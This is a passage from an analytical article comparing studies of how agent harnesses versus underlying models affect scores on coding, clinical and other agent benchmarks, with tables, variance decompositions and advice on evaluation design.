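| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 29.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 | 12.2 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 | 13.7 |
| MV | 1.7 | 1.2 | 4.2 | |

The average HV is 18.5 and the average MV is 2.4, a ratio of 7.8. There are nine ways to compare a pair of models across a pair of harnesses, and in six of them the two models changed places when the harness changed. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a point, which is one trial in 200.

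The ratio depends heavily on the study's design. Zhang and colleagues picked three models that were nearly tied on a coding leaderboard, with scores from 44.6 to 45.4, and built three very different harnesses, ranging from a bare loop to a fully equipped one. The step limit probably also widened the gap. In their logs, the minimal harness often reached a plausible fix and then failed, sometimes because it ran out of steps. In all the cases Liu and Han report, the average trial on their hard tasks took more than 50 steps, so the limit is tight.

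The noise in the grid is hard to judge. The two runs in every cell scored within a point of each other. If reruns flipped the outcome of 13% of tasks, the median rate Liu and Han found, two runs of 100 tasks would differ by about 3 points on average. Nine pairs this close would then be very unlikely.

HV and MV also overlap. Wang and colleagues prove, in their study of agents on clinical tasks, that in a balanced grid

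average HV = V_H + V_MH

average MV = V_M + V_MH

V_H is the variance of the harnesses' average scores, V_M is the variance of the models' average scores, and V_MH is the model-by-harness interaction, the part of the scores that depends on which model is paired with which harness. In the grid above, V_H is 16.7, V_M is 0.6 and V_MH is 1.8. About three-quarters of the average MV is therefore interaction, and the three models hardly differ on average. Since V_MH appears in both lines, the ratio exceeds 1 whenever V_H is larger than V_M, whatever the size of the interaction.

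### Gaps on public leaderboards

Zhang and colleagues also cite leaderboards, where the gaps are much larger. The most striking are from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), for which Kapoor and colleagues recorded 21,730 trials of nine models on nine benchmarks. One of the benchmarks is a random sample of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They ran it in both SWE-Agent, a harness built for fixing issues in repositories, and the HAL Generalist Agent, a harness built for many kinds of task.

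| Model | SWE-Agent, % | HAL Generalist, % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68 | 34 | 34 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 46 | 12 | 34 |
| o4-mini (low effort) | 54 | 6 | 48 |
| o4-mini (high effort) | 50 | 2 | 48 |

Gaps of 17 to 24 tasks out of 50 are too large to be noise. They show that a general harness can be a poor choice for specialised work, but they don't measure how much two good coding harnesses differ. The two harnesses also used very different amounts of computation. Kapoor and colleagues report that o4-mini at high effort cost $248 in SWE-Agent and $32 in the Generalist. A model that solves 25 tasks in one harness and only one in another probably met a specific obstacle in the second, such as a tool format it can't use.

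Other examples come from developers who improved their own harness. Zhang and colleagues list Grok 4, which scored 58.6% on SWE-bench Verified with SWE-agent and 72 to 75% with a harness from its maker, xAI. They also list an automatically improved harness that raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Developers publish the changes that worked and often measure them on the same tasks they used for tuning, so these gains overstate what a typical change achieves.

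### Production harnesses compared with reruns

Liu and Han ran seven models in each of three harnesses, Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. They used the harnesses as shipped, apart from aligning a few settings such as the step limit. Each model attempted the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had rated as taking more than an hour. Liu and Han repeated runs for every model, and for five of the models they did so in all three harnesses. The table gives average pass rates over one to three runs, calculated from the published counts.

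| Model | Claude Code, % | mini-SWE-agent, % | OpenCode, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 23.3 | 31.1 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 44.3 | 38.9 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 48.9 | 48.9 | 42.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 45.6 | 42.2 | 40.0 |
| HY4-Preview | 52.2 | 55.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.2 | 45.6 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7 | 82.2 | 84.4 |
| Average | 49.6 | 49.2 | 48.0 |

Each harness leads on two models, and two harnesses tie on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The averages differ by less than 2 points, and the 95% intervals for all three differences include zero.

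At the median, two runs of the same system had different results on 13% of the 45 tasks. The figure was also 13% for two runs with the same model in different harnesses, but 26% for two runs with different models in the same harness. The choice of files to edit showed the same pattern. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical sets of files, two trials of a task scored 0.80 when the same system was rerun, 0.79 when the harness changed and 0.74 when the model changed.

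Equal flip rates are weaker evidence than they look. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the two systems' chances of solving task i, then

flip rate after a swap = average of the two systems' rerun flip rates + average of (aᵢ − bᵢ)²

A harness that is 5 points better on every task adds only 0.05², or a quarter of a percentage point, to the flip rate. Nobody could detect that increase on 45 tasks, although many developers would pay for such a harness. The flip rates are still evidence against large changes on many individual tasks. Changing the model adds 12 or 13 points to the flip rate, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 35 points in the chance of solving a given task.

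In a second test, Liu and Han looked for tasks that one harness reliably wins. They used the two Qwen models, which had two runs in every harness, and found 12 cases where a pair of harnesses disagreed on a task in both runs. The same harness won both times in five cases, and the winner changed in seven. This split is consistent with chance, though 12 cases are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

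The larger set of 445 tasks, which four of the models attempted, gives better evidence on average differences. Averaged over those models, Claude Code scored 0.2 points higher than mini-SWE-agent, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. This is surprising because mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a shell and never shortens the conversation, so by Zhang and colleagues' argument it should do badly on long tasks. Current models seem able to do much of the error recovery themselves if the harness shows them the output of their commands.

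The data rule out a gap of more than 5 points in eight of the twelve comparisons between two harnesses running the same model. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points, and most of this gap coincided with the cut-off responses described in the section on limits. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks (90% interval 7 to 23). That lead is the largest of the 21 differences in the table above, so it is probably an overestimate. OpenCode led by less than 2 points on the other 445 tasks and by about 3 points over both sets together.

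Changing parts of a harness had little effect in one test. Claude Opus 5 stayed within one task of its usual score on the 45 hard tasks when Liu and Han removed Claude Code's editing tools, removed its shell, or used a release from a year earlier. The choice of harness also had little effect outside repository repair, at least for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, the data rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two harnesses.

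### Where the cost differences come from

The harness changed the cost more than the score, but again only for some models. The three- to fourfold gap mentioned in the section on tool-call budgets was between Claude Code and OpenCode, both running GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks. With Claude Opus 5.5, the most expensive harness cost only 8% more than the cheapest.

Liu and Han trace token use to three quantities. The first is the fixed block of instructions and tool descriptions that a harness sends with every step, which is about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code, 7,000 in OpenCode and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. The second is the conversation so far, which the harness also sends and which grows at different rates. The third is the number of steps the model takes. With GLM, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent took similar numbers of steps, so Claude Code used more tokens because its input was larger. With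 DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took about a third more steps than Claude Code and used the most tokens, despite having the shortest instructions.

With GLM, Claude Code cost more than OpenCode but did not perform detectably better. Claude Code passed 41 of 90 trials and OpenCode passed 36, while each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode.

### Adapters and the choice of harnesses

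Some published score gaps depend on how well the evaluator connected the harness to the benchmark. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose assistants such as OpenClaw on 350 coding tasks in eight groups of programming languages. Code called an adapter links each harness to the benchmark by handing over the task and collecting the result. With a minimal adapter, the model had to write its changes as a patch, a text format with exact line numbers and context. With the full adapter, the model edited the files and the benchmark's software extracted the changes.

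OpenClaw with GLM 5.1 solved 19.3% of the tasks with the minimal adapter and 71.2% with the full one. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4% for the same comparison.) This 52-point difference is larger than any gap on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cited above, even though the model and the harness were the same. With the minimal adapter, 69% of the patches could not be applied to the code. Nearly two-thirds of the rest solved the issue.

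Zheng and colleagues ran seven harnesses, all with full adapters, with three models, three times each. With Qwen 3.6-flash, Hermes Agent scored 62.8% and GenericAgent scored 38.5%. This 24.3-point gap was the largest between harnesses using the same model. GenericAgent is designed to save tokens, and its run cost $39 compared with $104 for Hermes, so part of the gap reflects unequal spending. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the same two harnesses were 10 points apart, and their runs cost $12 and $36.

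Hermes Agent had the highest score with all three models, leading OpenClaw by 1.9 points each time. If reruns flip 13% of tasks, the average of those three leads is about three standard errors from zero, so the lead is probably real on these tasks. This seems to contradict the finding that no harness leads consistently, but Liu and Han did not test either harness, and their design could not detect leads this small with a single model.

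Dan and colleagues tested three open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode on the 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2. Scores in the best and worst harness differed by about 1 point for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, which scored 84.1% in Pi and 91.6% in OpenCode. GLM and Kimi solved 96 to 98% of the tasks in every harness, so a harness could hardly improve their scores.

The next table puts four of these grids on one scale, calculated from the published scores. The standard deviations measure the spread among the models' averages and the spread among the harnesses' averages, and both include some noise. The row for Zheng and colleagues leaves out one of their seven harnesses, an automatically improved version of GenericAgent, because the search that produced it used the test tasks.

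| Study | Grid | Spread of model averages, points | Spread of harness averages, points | Average HV / average MV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses | 0.7 | 4.1 | 7.8 |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 models, 6 harnesses | 9.3 | 4.7 | 0.31 |
| Dan and colleagues | 3 models, 3 harnesses | 3.8 | 1.3 | 0.22 |
| Liu and Han, hard tasks | 7 models, 3 harnesses | 16.0 | 0.7 | 0.04 |

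The harnesses differed by about the same amount in both grids, but the ratio fell from 7.8 to 0.31 because the models in the second grid differed more from each other. The ratio therefore depends as much on which models the researchers chose as on how much harnesses matter. Among production coding harnesses, the averages differ by only about a point.

Three of the four grids include models of clearly unequal ability, so Zhang and colleagues' claim does not cover them. A fairer test uses only the four models that averaged between 43% and 53% on Liu and Han's hard tasks. The ratio then rises to about 0.4, which means the model still affects the score more than the harness does, but this estimate is very uncertain because it rests on 45 tasks. The claim holds for the harnesses that Zhang and colleagues built but does not seem to for three products that developers use every day.

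Single runs also make harness effects hard to judge, because the gap between the best and worst of several scores grows with noise and with the number of scores. Liu and Han cite Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark on which scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with one model and 16.8 points across twelve models in one harness. Most of these scores came from single runs. If each score had a standard error of 2.1 points, noise alone would produce an average gap of 4.9 points between the best and worst of five equally good harnesses. For twelve equally good models, that gap would be only about 7 points, so noise is much less likely to explain the spread between models.

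### Shares of variance on different scales

In Dan and colleagues' harness study, the task explains 32% of the variance in outcomes across all trials, the model 2.7%, the harness 0.3%, and the interaction between model and harness 0.4%. The 0.3% is on a different scale from the figure for a grid where the harness explains most of the variance, so the two can't be compared directly, and the 0.3% doesn't prove that harnesses don't matter.

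The variance of a single trial's outcome is p(1 − p), where p is the overall pass rate, and most of it comes from task difficulty and chance. Both largely average out when a score covers hundreds of tasks, which leaves mainly the effects of the model, the harness and their interaction. An effect that explains very little of the variance between single trials can therefore explain much of the variance between average scores.

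In Zhang and colleagues' grid, the harness accounts for about 88% of the variance between the nine average scores. The overall pass rate was 58%, so a single trial has a variance of 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.24. The harness variance of 16.7 squared percentage points is 0.00167 on that scale, which is only 0.7% of the single-trial variance, even though the grid was built to show large harness effects and had differences of up to 13 points. The model's share would be about 0.02%.

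The other 65% of the variance in the study by Dan and colleagues combines variation between runs of a task with any tendency of a model or harness to suit particular tasks. The two are mixed because the study counted only one attempt per task for each pairing of model and harness. Dan and colleagues describe all of it as variation between runs.

*Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 64,380 trials on SWE-bench Verified from 126 agent systems and measured how strongly trial length was associated with success in each system. The harness explained 64% of the differences between systems in this association, and the model explained 10%. In some systems a high error rate went with failure, and in about as many it went with success. These results are a good reason not to judge one harness by rules of thumb learned from another, but they don't show that the harness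 accounts for 64% of any system's score.

### Harnesses that suit some models

A harness change that helps one model may do nothing for another, and several studies tried to measure this interaction. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. He ran five models in three harnesses on 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. One harness was a plain loop of reasoning and tool calls, one split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and one had the model write a plan before carrying it out.

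The effect of the harness differed significantly between models (p < 0.0001), regardless of how Starace treated failed requests. At the easier level, Claude Haiku 4.5 got its worst score, 22.6%, with the harness that plans first, about 23 points below its score with its best harness. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% with the same design, the highest of any system at that level. Starace had also predicted that stronger models would depend less on the harness. This held for the three Claude models at the easier level, where the gap between the best and worst harness was 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus, but not at the harder level, where the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points.

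The study's headline figure, a 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7, is uncertain because a fault between Anthropic's service and its client software ended many Claude trials, mainly in the two harnesses with planning. Starace got 28 points by leaving those trials out and 14 by counting them as failures. The 14-point figure is too low because the harness did not cause the fault, and the 28-point figure may be too high if the lost trials were on harder questions.

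The plain loop also had different tools. It had a web browser instead of the search tool that the two planning harnesses used, and it had no text editor. For Opus, the planning harnesses improved the odds of success by similar factors, 3.3 and 3.6, although they organise the work differently. They had identical tools, so the tools may explain much of their shared advantage.

Wang and colleagues controlled more of these conditions. They served five open-weight models on their own machines and ran each model three times in each of five harnesses on 107 clinical tasks of four kinds. Averaged over the four kinds, the model explained 58% of the variance in mean scores, the harness 12%, the interaction 12%, and differences between repeated runs 18%. With all five models, the ratio of average HV to average MV was between 0.18 and 0.64. On questions about long patient histories, it rose to 1.45 when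 they kept only three of the models, another sign of how much the ratio depends on which models are included.

In 18 of 20 pairings of a model with a kind of task, the 95% interval for the best harness's lead over the runner-up included zero, so the lead could be due to chance. In the other two, the best harness was Claude Code, running GPT-OSS-120B.

The harness affected scores on calculations and patient histories mainly by changing how often the agent submitted a usable answer, which differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On questions that every harness had answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. One cause of failures to answer was a search function that hid the tool menu. When Wang and colleagues switched that function off in Hermes, Qwen3.6's success rate on 12 browser tasks rose from 17% to 50%.

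The rejected patches in OpenClaw and the cut-off responses in OpenCode are both cases where the harness stopped the model from delivering work it may have been able to do. Such faults can lower a score by tens of points, and developers can often fix them quickly once they read the logs. Harnesses without such faults tend to differ by a few points.

### One harness, the best harness or a full grid

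An evaluator can run all the models in one fixed harness, run each model in the harness that suits it best, or run several models in each of several harnesses. Zhang and colleagues' grid contains all three comparisons, and each has a different winner.

| Comparison | Question it answers | Winner in the grid | Lead, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed harness (the improved one) | Which model does best in this harness? | Kimi K2.6, 59.0% | 0.5 |
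| Best harness for each model | Which combination does best? | GLM-5.1, 65.5% | 2.0 |
| Average over the three harnesses | Which model does best across these harnesses? | GPT-5.4, 59.0% | 0.8 |

None of these leads is large enough to trust, but they show that the three questions can have different answers.

A fixed harness is the cheapest design and gives the cleanest comparison of models, but the comparison holds only for that harness. The harness also needs to leave the important decisions to the model. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) examines a benchmark on which agents collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the results. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers left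 those steps to the model and compared the records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 on a scale of 0 to 1. Both changes were necessary, because the original scoring rewarded well-formatted records whether or not they were correct.

Testing each model in its best harness answers a buyer's question, but this design is the easiest to bias. Choosing the best of several harnesses on the test tasks introduces the selection bias described earlier, and developers usually put more effort into tuning for their own model. In an invented example, model P solves 70% of a set of puzzle games in the standard harness and 95% in one its maker adapted for it, while model Q solves 80% in the standard harness and has no adapted harness.

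In the standard harness, Q scores 80% and P scores 70%. P's 95% in an adapted harness would be higher than Q's 80%, but Q would not have had a harness adapted to it. The 95% would still show that P can solve nearly all the games with suitable software. To find out which model is more capable at its best, an evaluator would have to adapt a harness to Q with similar effort.

A full grid, which runs every model in every harness, can show whether a ranking of models holds when the harness changes. Zhang and colleagues consider two models in two harnesses the minimum, with everything else held constant. Each model-harness pair needs at least one rerun, because a single run can't separate the interaction between model and harness from noise. A grid need not be expensive, since theirs cost $216 for 1,800 trials. However, 100 tasks per pair are too few to resolve gaps of a point or two, and every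 additional harness multiplies the number of trials.

The average over a grid also depends on which harnesses are in it. Three versions ranging from bare to fully equipped show how much harness engineering can add to a model, while three competing products show what a developer would gain or lose by switching. To rank models for general use, evaluators would need a sample of the harnesses that people run, and there is no agreed method yet for drawing one.
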